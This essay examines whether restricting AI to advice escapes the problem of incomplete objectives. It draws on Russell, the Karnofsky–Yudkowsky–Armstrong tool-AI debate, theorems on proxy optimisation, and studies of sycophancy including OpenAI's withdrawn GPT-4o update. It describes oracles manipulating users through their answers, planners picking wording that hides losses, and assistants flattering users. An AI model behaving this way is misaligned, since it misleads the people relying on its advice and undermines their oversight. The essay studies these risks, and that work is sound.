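# Whether Restricting AI to Advice Avoids the Problem of Incomplete Objectives

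## The incomplete-objective problem and the case for advice-only AI

Engineers usually direct an artificial intelligence (AI) system by giving it an objective, a quantity to maximise or minimise, such as games won or minutes of travel. An objective is incomplete if it leaves out something people care about. An incomplete objective can cause harm even when the system works correctly, because a system that pursues its goal well will sacrifice whatever the goal omits whenever doing so improves the score. A more capable system will find more opportunities to do this. One proposed solution is advice-only AI, which produces only answers, predictions or recommendations and leaves every action to people. Its defenders hope that those people will take into account what the objective leaves out.

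### Russell's standard model

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has given the problem its best-known general statement. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, uses the name "standard model" for the way the field has worked since its beginnings: people define a fixed, known objective and the machine does the rest. A route finder, for instance, receives a destination and a cost for each step, and returns the cheapest sequence of steps that gets there. A reinforcement learning system, which learns by trial and error, receives a reward function and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. It then learns the rule of behaviour that maximises the expected value of

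r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t. Whatever has no place in the reward has no weight in the sum, and the system's choices depend on it only where it happens to raise or lower the reward.

Incomplete objectives are not a problem in chess, because the rules define winning completely. Russell argues that outside games and laboratories, people are very unlikely to be able to state their objectives completely and correctly. He recalls the story of the genie who grants three wishes, in which the third wish is always to undo the first two.

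Russell describes an everyday case, the social media feed, in another essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. The algorithm that picks the posts typically maximises clicks or something close to them. Clicks are a proxy, a measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of what people want. The algorithm can get more clicks by finding posts that suit the reader, or by showing posts that gradually turn the reader into someone whose clicks are easier to predict. The second method is worse, but the click count doesn't distinguish between them. Russell holds that feeds do learn to change their readers in this way, and that the effect may be adding to polarisation in many countries. He cites only a magazine article that he co-wrote, which is thin support for the empirical claim, though the gap in the objective is clear without that evidence.

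Russell's own remedy is to change the objective. His machine would start out uncertain about what people prefer and would learn from their behaviour as it worked. The advice-only proposal keeps the objective as it is and removes the machine's ability to act. Russell states the problem for agents, which AI researchers define as entities that perceive and act, so a machine that cannot act seems to avoid the problem.

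### Karnofsky's tool

The version of the proposal still debated today comes from Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In May 2012 he published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* on the web forum LessWrong to explain why he would not recommend donations to the institute, a research charity that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute wanted a theory for giving a vastly superhuman AI goals in harmony with human values. Karnofsky complained that it had ignored a simpler possibility, which he called tool AI. Two of the institute's staff posted replies, according to the Alignment Forum's *Holden Karnofsky* page. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, denied that showing people plans was as simple or as safe as it sounded.

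Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which considers several routes, scores each on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. The user can print the route, send it to a phone, or change some settings to get a different one. Karnofsky wrote that the information is there "for me to consider, use and export or discard as I wish".

He then described the difference between a tool and an agent in terms of their instructions. Both programs first calculate which action A would maximise a parameter P, given an existing set of data D. The agent then executes A, while the tool summarises the calculation for the user, showing what A is, its probable intermediate outcomes, and which other actions also score well on P. Wherever programmers can separate the calculation from the execution, they can turn one program into the other by changing the second instruction.

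Suppose that P counts only minutes, and that the quickest route runs past a primary school just as the children come out. A self-driving car following the agent's instructions takes that route. A driver who sees the same route on a screen remembers the school and goes another way, which takes three minutes longer. P was equally incomplete in both cases, but the driver supplied the missing consideration, so nobody had to think of schools when writing the program.

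Karnofsky distinguished his tool from an oracle, which Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) define in *Thinking inside the box* as an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". He read their paper as assuming that an oracle is an agent with its own drive, whose outputs people have restricted. His tool was supposed to have no such drive. He conceded that it might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first, but he saw no reason to expect it to deceive anyone on purpose, and he thought it a category error to describe such a program as "wanting" anything. This is a claim about how the system works internally, which goes well beyond a limit on its outputs. A developer can therefore promise that a system will only give advice without specifying whether it is a tool or a restricted agent.

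Karnofsky thought a very capable system could be a tool in this sense, mainly because the software he knew already worked that way. IBM's Watson, which played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could simply display its leading candidate answers with a score for each. He also suspected, without much confidence, that intelligence always involves listing possible actions and scoring them before carrying any out. Yudkowsky had argued in an earlier post, *Dreams of Friendliness*, that even a question-answering AI needs goals to decide how to think. Karnofsky found this vague and replied that ordinary software seemed to work without goals.

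His survey of software was selective. When another LessWrong user reposted the argument as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a commenter pointed to programs that already acted unprompted, such as scripts that check servers and send mail, and the robot that cleaned the commenter's living room. Later support came from Eric Drexler's 2019 report *Reframing superintelligence*, which objects to picturing advanced AI as a rational agent with a mind and instead describes AI systems as providers of services. But Drexler's services include carrying out tasks. He argues that intelligence need not come as a single goal-directed agent, and leaves open whether it should be limited to advice.

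### Three kinds of adviser

"Advice" covers systems with different selection criteria, and this difference matters to the argument. A selection criterion is the standard for ranking one answer above another, either in training or when the system produces the answer.

A predictor is an oracle whose answers are probabilities or forecasts. For example, it might give a 5 per cent chance that a river will flood this winter. Its selection criterion is accuracy, and it does not rank possible responses to the flood. The criterion therefore does not seem to need a specification of human values, which could be incomplete. For this reason, some researchers who distrust AI agents have put their hopes in predictors. Yoshua Bengio, for instance, has proposed Scientist AI, a system meant to explain and predict without pursuing goals in the world.

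A planner, such as Google Maps or a program that proposes a treatment for a patient, recommends what to do. It ranks options by some parameter P of their outcomes, so an omission in P changes which option ranks first.

A conversational adviser, such as a chat assistant, talks with the user over many turns. It gives reasons for its recommendations, chooses what to mention first, and responds to the user's doubts as they come up. Developers commonly train such systems on people's ratings of their answers, so the training criterion includes whatever makes people rate an answer highly. In one conversation, someone who asks a chat assistant about a job offer may get a forecast of the firm's prospects, a plan for negotiating the salary, and several paragraphs defending the plan.

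### The argument in four premises

Spelled out, the hope that advice-only AI escapes the problem altogether rests on this argument:

1. An incomplete objective does harm only through action.
2. An adviser takes no action.
3. The person who acts holds the full set of values, including the ones that the objective leaves out.
4. That person will reject advice that offends those values.

Therefore the omission does no harm.

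Premises 1 and 2 imply that any harm has to pass through somebody's decision, and premises 3 and 4 imply that whoever makes that decision will prevent the harm. Karnofsky made a weaker claim, that tools are dangerous but much safer than agents. The stronger argument is still useful because the several kinds of objection to advice-only AI do not all apply to the same step.

Premise 1 is doubtful wherever advice itself changes the person who reads it. A social media feed is already close to an advice-only system, since it shows posts and the reader decides what to click. If Russell is right about feeds, the harm builds up through changes in what readers believe and want, without anyone carrying out a plan that a sensible person would have vetoed. Training conversational advisers on human approval raises the same worry, because it can produce sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they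 want to hear at the expense of accuracy. A false belief about one's own health or finances is a harm even before one acts on it.

The definition of an oracle shows the weak point in premise 2, because the phrase "except by answering questions" counts answering as something the system does in the world. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rorke, 2017) uses a similar definition and warns that most oracles would be motivated to gain control by manipulating users through the content of their answers. An answer can also cause harm without such a motive. If a trusted forecaster announces that a bank is likely to fail, depositors may withdraw their money and the bank may fail as a result. This problem for premise 2 affects predictors as much as planners. The premise also stops holding if somebody connects the adviser to the controls, which one commenter on the reposted argument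 thought would be relatively easy.

Premise 3 works well for a driver alone in a car, but less well for Russell's example of recommending medical treatments, where the relevant preferences belong to patients, families, doctors, insurers, hospital systems and taxpayers. The doctor who signs the prescription holds some of these preferences and has to guess at the rest. Russell also notes that people's preferences change with experience. Reading advice over a long period may therefore change the preferences that the argument relies on to catch mistakes in the advice.

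The argument depends most on premise 4. To reject a harmful recommendation, a person must be able to see that it is harmful, and having the right values is not enough for that. The driver in the example could see it because they happened to know the street. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky asks whether an oracle would consider the consequences of its own answers, and whether it would care about them as the questioner does and give warning if something of value were at stake. His question separates the person's values from the machine's knowledge of what the plan will do, which premise 4 treats as one thing. A summary written to report P may leave out consequences the person would object to, and premise 4 is in difficulty if the omission shapes the recommendation without being visible in it. Automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's advice without adequate checking, is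 another difficulty, since people who have stopped checking can miss even a visible fault. Sycophancy is a problem here too, because if training has selected advice for being agreeable, it will seldom prompt the rejection that premise 4 assumes.

### What advice gains over action

If any premise fails, it no longer follows that the omission does no harm. An incomplete objective may still do less harm in an adviser than in an agent, and there is considerable support for that claim.

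An advice-only AI lets people pause before each action. Karnofsky believed that complex plans usually fail without feedback along the way. He imagined a team that had written a seemingly safe objective for a superhuman agent, with a formal proof checked by 100 of the world's most capable people, and he put the chance of disaster on switching the agent on above 90 per cent. This was a personal estimate, and he admitted he had no tight argument for it, but he could point to cryptography, where proofs of security still turn out to be wrong, or to prove the wrong thing, after decades of practice. With an adviser, people can try a recommendation on a small scale, see what happens and correct the parameter before the next one, whereas the agent in his example would already be acting on the world.

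Advice also has fewer direct ways to affect the world. An agent that can act in many ways can disturb anything its objective omits, whereas a route on a screen changes nothing until somebody drives it. Karnofsky extended the point to gathering information. A tool works with the data it is given, and if more data would improve the answer, it can report this and explain how to collect them, leaving people to decide whether to do so. He was willing to relax the rule one domain at a time, once experience had shown that a particular human check no longer found any problems.

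If an AI only gives advice, the user can ignore it. A driver who judged every route perfectly would never be worse off for seeing a suggested route, because the usual one would still be available. Real drivers judge imperfectly, so bad advice can leave them worse off, but being able to do what they would have done anyway limits the harm. The owner of an AI agent that acts on its own lacks this protection. Showing the alternatives and their scores makes the option to reject a suggestion more useful, because the user can switch to one of them.

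The advantage most relevant to incomplete objectives is that nobody has to specify all human values beforehand. In what Russell calls the standard model, people must do this before the machine starts. An adviser needs only enough of those values to produce options worth considering, and the person applies the rest case by case, often without being able to say in advance what they would be. A Google Maps user who changes the settings and asks again is adding a preference that the first request left out. Russell wants something similar in his own design, where the machine gets information about people's preferences while it runs.

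Some defenders would go further and use the adviser to work on the problem of objectives. Karnofsky thought that a capable tool could let researchers safely test a proposed objective before giving it to any agent. In a message to the SL4 mailing list, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a wise person could ask questions whose answers would make later steps safer, and that it might be easier to persuade people to ask a few such questions than to build a friendly world-transforming AI. He granted that an unwise person might ask dangerous questions, but presumably that person would otherwise build an unsafe world-transforming AI directly.

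## How an omitted consideration enters a recommendation

Before a person reads a recommendation, the planner has adopted a standard for comparing plans, searched through some of them, discarded nearly all and described the one it selected. Premise 4, that the person will reject advice that offends their values, applies only after these steps. An omission can enter at any of them, and in some cases the reader has little chance of catching it.

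### From question to recommendation

Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) went through these steps in an email exchange a year before the LessWrong post. Karnofsky was arguing to Jaan Tallinn, a programmer, that a very capable AI could work like Google Maps, and he wrote the design out as a short program:

1. Turn the user's request into a utility function, which gives every outcome a score.
2. Take each possible action in turn and predict its outcome from a fixed body of data.
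3. Score that outcome, and keep the action if it beats the best one so far.
4. When no actions remain, report the leader in a display that breaks it into parts and shows predictions for different times and conditions.

Suppose a hospital manager asks such a program for the cheapest way to shorten the waiting list for hip operations. The program builds a score that rises as the list gets shorter and falls as costs go up. One candidate plan removes any patient who misses a single appointment. The program correctly predicts that this will shorten the list by a third at almost no cost, so it ranks the plan first and gives the manager a report on the length of the list and the money spent. The report is accurate, but the manager also cares whether people in pain get their operations, and the score had no term for that.

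The omission in this case entered with the score, but other steps also require choices, such as how to find candidates, because no program can go through every possible action. Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, pointed out that even Google Maps doesn't check every route. If he were designing it, he would start with A*, a standard search method that uses an estimate of the remaining distance to decide which partial routes to extend. If that were too slow, he would try weighted A*, which is faster but guarantees only that the route's length is within a known factor of the shortest. Harder problems have no good estimate of distance. Researchers took about thirty years to show that 20 moves are enough to solve any position of a Rubik's Cube, and Yudkowsky noted that they still had no way to compute the shortest solution for every position. A real planner's recommendation therefore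 depends on both its score and which plans its search finds easily. If the search never finds the plan to hire a second surgeon, the manager cannot pick it from the display.

A designer has to decide what a program will predict. Yudkowsky's extreme case was AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent, which predicts only its own sensory input. A designer can make AIXI optimise any function of that input but cannot write down a goal about the world outside, so the score could not include a request about patients. Karnofsky replied that he was using AIXI only because someone had defined it exactly, and that Google Maps makes useful predictions about real roads from a limited set of inputs. His reply is fair for roads, where engineers know which features matter to a driver, but the hospital's program would need a model in which patients who leave the list still have painful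 hips.

Yudkowsky's central point was that a program can suggest a plan only after it has ranked the outcomes of different plans, and somebody has to define that ranking, even though "just make suggestions" sounds like a safety measure in English. He concluded that the builders of a planner would need nearly the same skills as the builders of an agent, since the insides of the two systems "would look a lot more similar than the outsides". He was right about what the builders must specify. That doesn't mean a mistake in the specification does as much harm in a planner as in an agent, and he didn't claim that it does. He wrote that he had tried to work out exactly what people gain when a human approves an AI's suggestion, but hadn't got far in stating it precisely.

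### What maximising an incomplete score does

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses what happens when a machine fully optimises a score that omits some of what a person values. In the model, the state of the world has L attributes, and the person's true utility U rises with each of them. Each attribute has a lower bound. Raising any attribute uses limited resources, so once these are fully in use, more of one attribute requires less of another. The machine receives a proxy that rises with some of the attributes and ignores the rest. It changes the world step by step until the proxy reaches, or comes arbitrarily close to, its highest feasible value.

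Their first theorem is that if this process settles at some point, every omitted attribute is at its lower bound there. If an omitted attribute were still above its bound, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute included in the proxy. That would increase the proxy, so the process could not have settled. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the result unsurprising and add that the final state may not be bad, since some attributes can fall to their minimum without much harm.

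The second theorem gives the exact condition under which the harm has no limit. The condition is that, for every level of utility u, the set of feasible states in which the person's true utility is at least u is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction must become either impossible or undesirable. If the condition holds, then for every u, every continuous and strictly increasing proxy that omits an attribute, and every attribute it omits, there is a threshold B such that if the omitted attribute can fall below B, optimising the proxy brings true utility down to u or lower in the limit. The condition is necessary as well as sufficient. A version of diminishing returns is enough to satisfy it. Roughly, the value a person gets from the resources spent on an attribute must shrink towards zero as the attribute grows, and the attributes must contribute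 separately to both utility and resource use.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a content feed that has four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The designers score only the first two, which are easier to measure. As the system optimizes this proxy, true utility rises for a while, levels off and then falls quickly. The same thing eventually happens if the designers score any other pair.

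These theorems describe agents that act on the world, with a person who can change it only through the machine. An advice-only AI reverses these roles. For a planner, the first theorem therefore applies to the top-ranked plan, but not to whether anyone adopts it. The theorem also assumes that the machine optimises completely. A weaker planner may stop while the proxy and the true utility are still rising together, which is one reason advice from modest systems can be good even though their scores omit a great deal.

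Including every attribute in the score would not be enough either, if the score rewards the wrong thing. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers a proxy that matches the true reward everywhere except at an instrumental goal, a state useful only as a means to something else. The terminal goal has a large reward M, and the proxy mistakenly assigns M/20 to the instrumental goal. For some values of the other parameters, the policy with the highest average proxy reward stays at the instrumental goal permanently, because an agent that goes on to the terminal goal must then spend a very long time in a common state, which lowers the average. Similarly, a financial planner that gave slight credit to saving for its own sake might keep recommending that its user save.

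### A worked example

The smallest case of an omitted attribute has two attributes. In this illustration, someone has 100 free hours a month to divide between practising the piano (a hours) and seeing friends (b hours). The true value of a division is √a + √b, with a + b = 100 and neither below zero, but the adviser scores only √a.

| Plan | a | b | Adviser's score, √a | True value, √a + √b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
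| Status quo | 36 | 64 | 6 | 14 |
| Equal split | 50 | 50 | 7.07 | 14.14 |
| Status quo reversed | 64 | 36 | 8 | 14 |
| Top recommendation | 100 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The adviser recommends spending every hour at the piano. This raises its score from 6 to 10 and lowers the true value from 14 to 10. Hours with friends, the omitted attribute, fall to their lower bound of zero, as the first theorem requires. The loss stops at 4 because those hours cannot fall any further, so the example does not show the unlimited harm described in the second theorem.

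Suppose b is something that can keep getting worse, such as a bank balance. Let the true value be −2⁻ᵃ − 2⁻ᵇ, with a + b = 100, and let the adviser score only the first term. At the status quo, the true value is practically zero. If b can fall to −10, the top recommendation has a true value of about −1,000. If b can fall to −20, that value is about −1,000,000. The adviser's score barely changes between the two cases because the term it scores is already close to its maximum of zero.

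In the piano example, an agent would carry out the top plan and the loss would be 4. With an adviser, suppose that the person notices the loss of b with probability p and then keeps the status quo. Otherwise they follow the advice. The expected loss is

p × 0 + (1 − p) × 4 = 4(1 − p).

If p is 0.9, advice cuts the expected loss from 4 to 0.4, which is one simple way to quantify what human approval adds. But the score is as incomplete as before. Instead of deciding in advance everything that matters, people now have to notice what is missing from a particular plan.

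Detection is often easier. Almost anyone would notice that a month of nothing but piano leaves no time for friends. But detection has to be more reliable when the potential loss is larger. If the loss were 40 instead of 4, p would have to reach 0.99 to keep the expected loss at 0.4. A person who rejects all advice makes p equal to 1 but gets no benefit from the adviser. Experiments on automation bias have measured how often people catch bad advice.

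### The summary as a second objective

The hospital manager learned nothing about the patients because the program described its plan in terms of its score. A fuller summary would have mentioned them, but something has to determine what a full summary contains. Stuart Armstrong, one of the researchers who defined oracles, made this the centre of his case against tool AI in *Tools versus agents* (2012). He assumes a superintelligent planner and observes that its best plan would be a series of instructions, such as funding a certain laboratory or emailing a certain politician. People reading the instructions would depend on the summary to learn what the whole series would do. Armstrong therefore considers the rule for writing summaries to be an objective, which plays the role that the utility function plays in an agent.

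Armstrong considered several possible rules for judging summaries. One rule counts a summary as good if people in the future would agree that it was. Depending on how agreement is defined, a plan to lobotomise everybody could rank first under the description "cure all humans", because the survivors would not object. Any rule that judges summaries by people's reactions is open to such plans, and training on user ratings is a mild, everyday form of such a rule. An objective definition of a good summary would not depend on reactions, but if it omitted something like human autonomy, the planner would disregard it, just as it would an attribute missing from the score. People can't choose the rule by comparing sample summaries either, because they don't know what plans the samples describe. Armstrong thought that practice on toy problems and occasional spot checks would make a planner only slightly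 safer than a free agent.

Yudkowsky reached a similar conclusion by considering what a reporting step might optimise. If it selects for good outcomes, it may produce a false statement that leads the user to do something the system rates as good. If it selects for the user's happiness, it will favour messages that persuade people to take drugs. Even selecting for accurate belief, which looks safest, can favour a message that becomes accurate by changing what the user does.

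In a comment under Yudkowsky's reply, Karnofsky answered that computing a plan and choosing how to present it can be separate operations. His program would compute the best policy and then "print" it with a fixed algorithm that no utility function controls. A second fixed algorithm would answer questions of the form "What will be its effect on ___?"

The piano example shows the effect of this separation. Suppose that the adviser can word its top plan plainly, so that the person notices the loss with probability 0.9, or in flattering terms that reduce the probability to 0.1. If the adviser scores a plan as though somebody will carry it out, both versions score 10 and it has no reason to prefer the flattering one. If it instead scores what will happen after the person has read the advice, the plain version has an expected score of 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 10 = 6.4 and the flattering version has 0.1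 × 6 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.6, so it selects the wording that hides the loss. A commenter under Armstrong's post argued that the dispute over tools depends on whether the parameter P includes people's responses to the plan. Karnofsky's design leaves those responses out of P, which removes the pressure towards deceptive summaries.

A fixed printing algorithm does not make the summaries complete, because it can leave out friends, or patients, if nobody wrote a line to print them. Yudkowsky's example was a pair of plans for getting his grandmother out of a burning house, one of which destroys her music collection. A program that doesn't know music is valuable may not list the destruction as an effect. Programming it to report every changed file would cover a collection stored on a computer, but it would then also have to report changes to its own internal files, and a list of all the consequences of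 an action has no end. He also suspected that explaining anything to a person requires predicting what that person will understand, in which case no fixed algorithm could do it.

Karnofsky replied that engineers solve this problem all the time. He could not understand the raw calculations inside Google Maps, but its route display showed him what he needed to know. Yudkowsky countered that the winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a competition to predict film ratings, blended 107 algorithms, which made any single recommendation very hard to explain. Karnofsky guessed that the winners had good interfaces for seeing the reasons behind its recommendations. Neither of them had looked into it, so the example doesn't support either side. Route maps do support Karnofsky, but they have had many millions of users, who complain when the display leaves out something they need. A plan that a hospital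 will adopt once has had no such feedback.

### Ways to improve detection

The obvious remedy is to show several plans, but whether this raises p depends on how the adviser chooses them. In the piano example, with whole hours only, the second plan on the list is 99 hours of practice and the third is 98, with true values of about 10.9 and 11.3. The first plan as good as the status quo is 37th, and the first better one is 38th. Armstrong expected a superintelligent planner to produce lists like this, with pages of minor variations on the same terrible idea. He granted that even such a list would be useful, since it would show the users that they had to correct the objective. Asking for plans that differ widely works better here. A list at intervals of 25 hours has the equal split in third place, because a and b trade off directly and varying the practice hours also varies the time with friends.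 If the adviser varies something unrelated to the omission, every plan on the list will have the same fault.

Displaying more attributes raises p further. A column for hours with friends would show a zero beside the top recommendation. Anyone who thinks of adding this column could also have included friends in the score, but scoring requires a weight for how much practice an hour with friends is worth, which the reader of a display doesn't need to supply. The extra columns cover only what somebody thought of displaying, and each one makes the others easier to overlook.

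The user can also ask about side effects. An honest planner with an adequate model will answer a specific question such as "What happens to my time with friends?", but the user must already suspect where the harm is to ask it. If the user asks more generally, "Are there any side effects?", the system has to decide which effects are worth mentioning, which is the same difficulty as in the example of the grandmother's music.

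The person could make the request stricter by asking for a plan that improves the score and changes nothing else. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this works in their model if the proxy values the included attributes as the person would with the omitted ones held fixed, because any gain in the proxy is then an equal gain in true utility. They also say this is hard to require when the list of omitted attributes is long and unknown. In the piano example, the stricter request would protect the friendships but rule out any improvement, because all 100 hours are already in use.

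Other measures reduce the loss from bad advice without changing p. Tallinn suggested that a safe optimiser should seek enough of a parameter instead of maximising it. If the piano adviser aimed for a score of 7, it would recommend 49 hours of practice, and the true value would be about 14.14. If it aimed for 9, it would recommend 81 hours, and the true value would fall to about 13.4. Somebody has to choose the target, and which targets are safe depends on the attribute that the score leaves out.

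A user can also follow the advice in small steps and reconsider after each one. At the status quo, one more hour of practice is worth more than the hour with friends that it replaces, so the first steps towards the adviser's plan raise the true value. It keeps rising until the user spends equal hours on practice and with friends. Each step after that lowers it, although it falls below its status quo level only when practice exceeds 64 hours.

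Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version of this. At each stage, the person gives the machine a proxy made of the attributes that currently matter most per unit of resources, and replaces it when the balance shifts. If the machine doesn't waste resources or change the world too quickly for people to react, true utility improves at each stage as long as some attributes matter more than the rest. If the machine might waste resources, the worst case is so bad that the safest policy is to switch it off at once. Their result supports Karnofsky's habit of adjusting and asking again, provided the person can see how the omitted attributes are changing.

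Defenders of advice can also propose asking only narrow questions with checkable answers. A Rubik's Cube solution, for example, is hard to find but easy to check. Another commenter under Armstrong's post proposed a mathematical oracle that would receive a set of axioms and a statement, return a proof or a disproof, and reset after each problem. A proof checker is very likely to catch a bad proof, so p is close to 1 for errors of reasoning. But checking shows only that an answer meets the question as stated, so an auditor could confirm only that the hospital's waiting list fell by a third. A mathematical question usually includes everything that matters to the answer, but a question about running a hospital seldom does. People who ask only narrow questions have to combine the answers into a plan themselves. They are then more likely to understand what the plan does, but they lose the help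 with planning that they wanted from an adviser.

### Plans too complex to veto

All these measures assume that people can recognise a harm when they see it. Yudkowsky's counterexample was the chess computer Deep Blue. If it advises moving a pawn, the full explanation is a tree of billions of possible continuations. A planner might also propose a DNA sequence and predict that the resulting protein will cure cancer, but no one could tell from the sequence whether the protein would even fold into the right shape. A laboratory could test the folding, but its tests would detect only the kinds of harm someone had thought to test for. Requiring plans to be understandable adds another term to the objective, and someone must then define "understandable".

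Reviewers can miss a harm in a long plan even when each step is clear. Two medicines may be safe separately but dangerous together, and a doctor who assesses one prescription at a time will approve both. The same can happen when a committee divides a plan of two hundred steps among its members. Even if they all hold the right values and check their parts conscientiously, p can be close to zero because the harm comes from how the parts combine.

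Some commenters on Armstrong's post thought the problem came from his own assumptions. One suspected that Karnofsky had in mind a more transparent and much less powerful tool than Armstrong's, and suggested using simpler AI systems to monitor more complex ones. Another pointed to spam filters, whose method engineers understand even though no one can interpret all their parameters. Yudkowsky intended to keep parts of his own AI readable to its programmers, and guessed that this might account for 30 per cent of the total difficulty. So how much the reader understands depends partly on how much effort the designers put into it. But a monitor would need its own rule for which effects to flag, and that rule can omit things too.

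The power to refuse still excludes some plans, as Armstrong acknowledged. He imagined one that begins by killing Abdul, then Beatrice, then Claude. An agent could start on this plan itself, but a planner that relies on people to act would fail, because even if the wording hid the purpose, people would grow suspicious after the first deaths and stop. If the planner predicts how people will behave, it will give such a plan a low score and never propose it. But the same calculation gives high scores to plans that people cannot stop once they have begun, or will not want to stop until it is too late. Keeping people's responses out of the score, as Karnofsky proposed, removes the preference for such plans. His planner could still recommend an irreversible plan by accident, and if the damage appeared only after the last step, the people carrying it out would have had no reason to stop earlier.

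## How training on human approval shapes advice

Karnofsky wanted to keep people's reactions to a plan out of the planner's score, but developers of chat assistants base much of an assistant's score on such reactions. They do this because nobody can write a formula for a helpful reply to someone who is thinking of leaving a job, but most people can read two replies and say which they prefer.

### From comparisons to a reward

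Training starts with a language model that has already learned to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. Developers adjust it on examples of good answers and then collect comparisons, in which a person reads a question x with two answers, A and B, and picks one. They use many thousands of these choices to fit a second model, called a reward model or preference model, which gives every answer a number r. The standard formula connecting the numbers with the choices is

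P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(x, B) − r(x, A)))

Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time, and an answer 1 point ahead wins about 73 per cent of the time. Fitting the reward model means finding the values of r that make the recorded choices most probable.

Next, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty of strength β for drifting from the starting model. If training reaches its optimum, each answer's probability is proportional to its starting probability multiplied by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score.

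Suppose a woman asks whether to put £20,000 of savings into a café that her friend is opening. One answer praises her loyalty and calls the plan exciting. The other warns that she could lose much of the money and asks how she would manage without it. If 70 out of 100 raters prefer the first answer, its reward is higher by ln(70/30), or about 0.85. With β at 1, a model that gave the two answers equally often before training would flatter her 70 per cent of the time afterwards. With β at 0.2, it would flatter her about 99 per cent of the time, even though 30 of the 100 raters preferred the warning.

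The reward model in this example represents the raters accurately, but they made their choice before anyone could know what would happen to the café. Training therefore selects for advice that raters approve of when they read it. How the advice turns out affects r only as far as the raters foresaw it.

For many questions, approval is a good proxy. A reader can run code straight away, and a rater who knew the restaurant trade would probably mark down the cheerful answer. Approval is a worse proxy when the result comes late or the rater never hears about it. It may also be worse when the rater is the person who asked, since the woman has more reason than a stranger to enjoy hearing that she is loyal.

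Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) note in *Who's in Charge?* that developers now often supplement human comparisons with synthetic training data generated from written principles, although human feedback still plays a central part.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released an update to its GPT-4o model and began withdrawing the update three days after completing the rollout. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

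OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes that this change and several others, including fresher data and changes to memory, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

The café example shows how a modest change in weights can have this effect. Suppose the main signal puts the candid answer 1 point ahead, while the thumbs signal puts the flattering answer 0.85 points ahead. If the thumbs signal has weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the flattering answer leads by 0.85w − (1 − w), which is positive when w exceeds about 0.54. Raising w from 0.5 to 0.6 therefore changes the winner from the candid answer to the flattering one.

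Before OpenAI released the update, its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model liked it. But such trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so this one was unlikely to expose a model that pleased people too much. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' response, a decision it later described as wrong.

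OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment, and its account includes no controlled experiment in which the thumbs signal was the only change to training. The company also noticed the problem within days, partly through user feedback, which suggests that people object to flattery when there is enough of it.

### How flattering advice affects judgement

Milder flattery was common before that update and in other companies' models. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on the kinds of question people take to an adviser. Among replies that explicitly approved or disapproved of what the user had done or planned to do, they measured the share that approved. On 3,027 general requests for advice, human respondents approved 39 per cent of the time, and the models' rate was 48 per cent higher on average. The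 models also approved of 47 per cent of the actions in a set of 6,560 statements about deception, illegality and other potentially harmful conduct.

A third test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts whose writers other users had judged to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of them. This selection set the human rate at zero, so the 51 per cent includes ordinary disagreement as well as flattery. The rate for general advice has a different weakness. Most replies took no explicit side, so the median model gave only 885 that could be counted.

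Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in a preprint with the same title that these tests took place between March and August 2025. The models included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and a version of GPT-4o older than the withdrawn update. Newer systems have since replaced these models, so the rates may not hold for the assistants people use in late 2026.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they described a real conflict from their own lives in an eight-round chat with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to treat the user's actions either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as the opposite. The table shows how much endorsing replies changed participants' answers, on scales from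 1 to 7, compared with critical ones.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, warm or machine-like style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dilemma, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict. They apologised or admitted fault in 75 per cent of letters written after critical replies, compared with 50 per cent after endorsing ones. Neither the tone of the reply nor the label significantly changed how far participants thought they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends. People trusted a reply less if they believed it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much.

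These experiments had no neutral adviser, so part of each gap may come from the critical replies making people more apologetic. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that people often read neutral replies as approval. The critical model in the live chats also had instructions to disapprove of everyone, including people who had done nothing wrong, and for them an apology isn't obviously the better result. The imagined dilemmas avoid this problem because the forum had already judged the person to be at fault, but they measure what people say they would do in somebody else's place.

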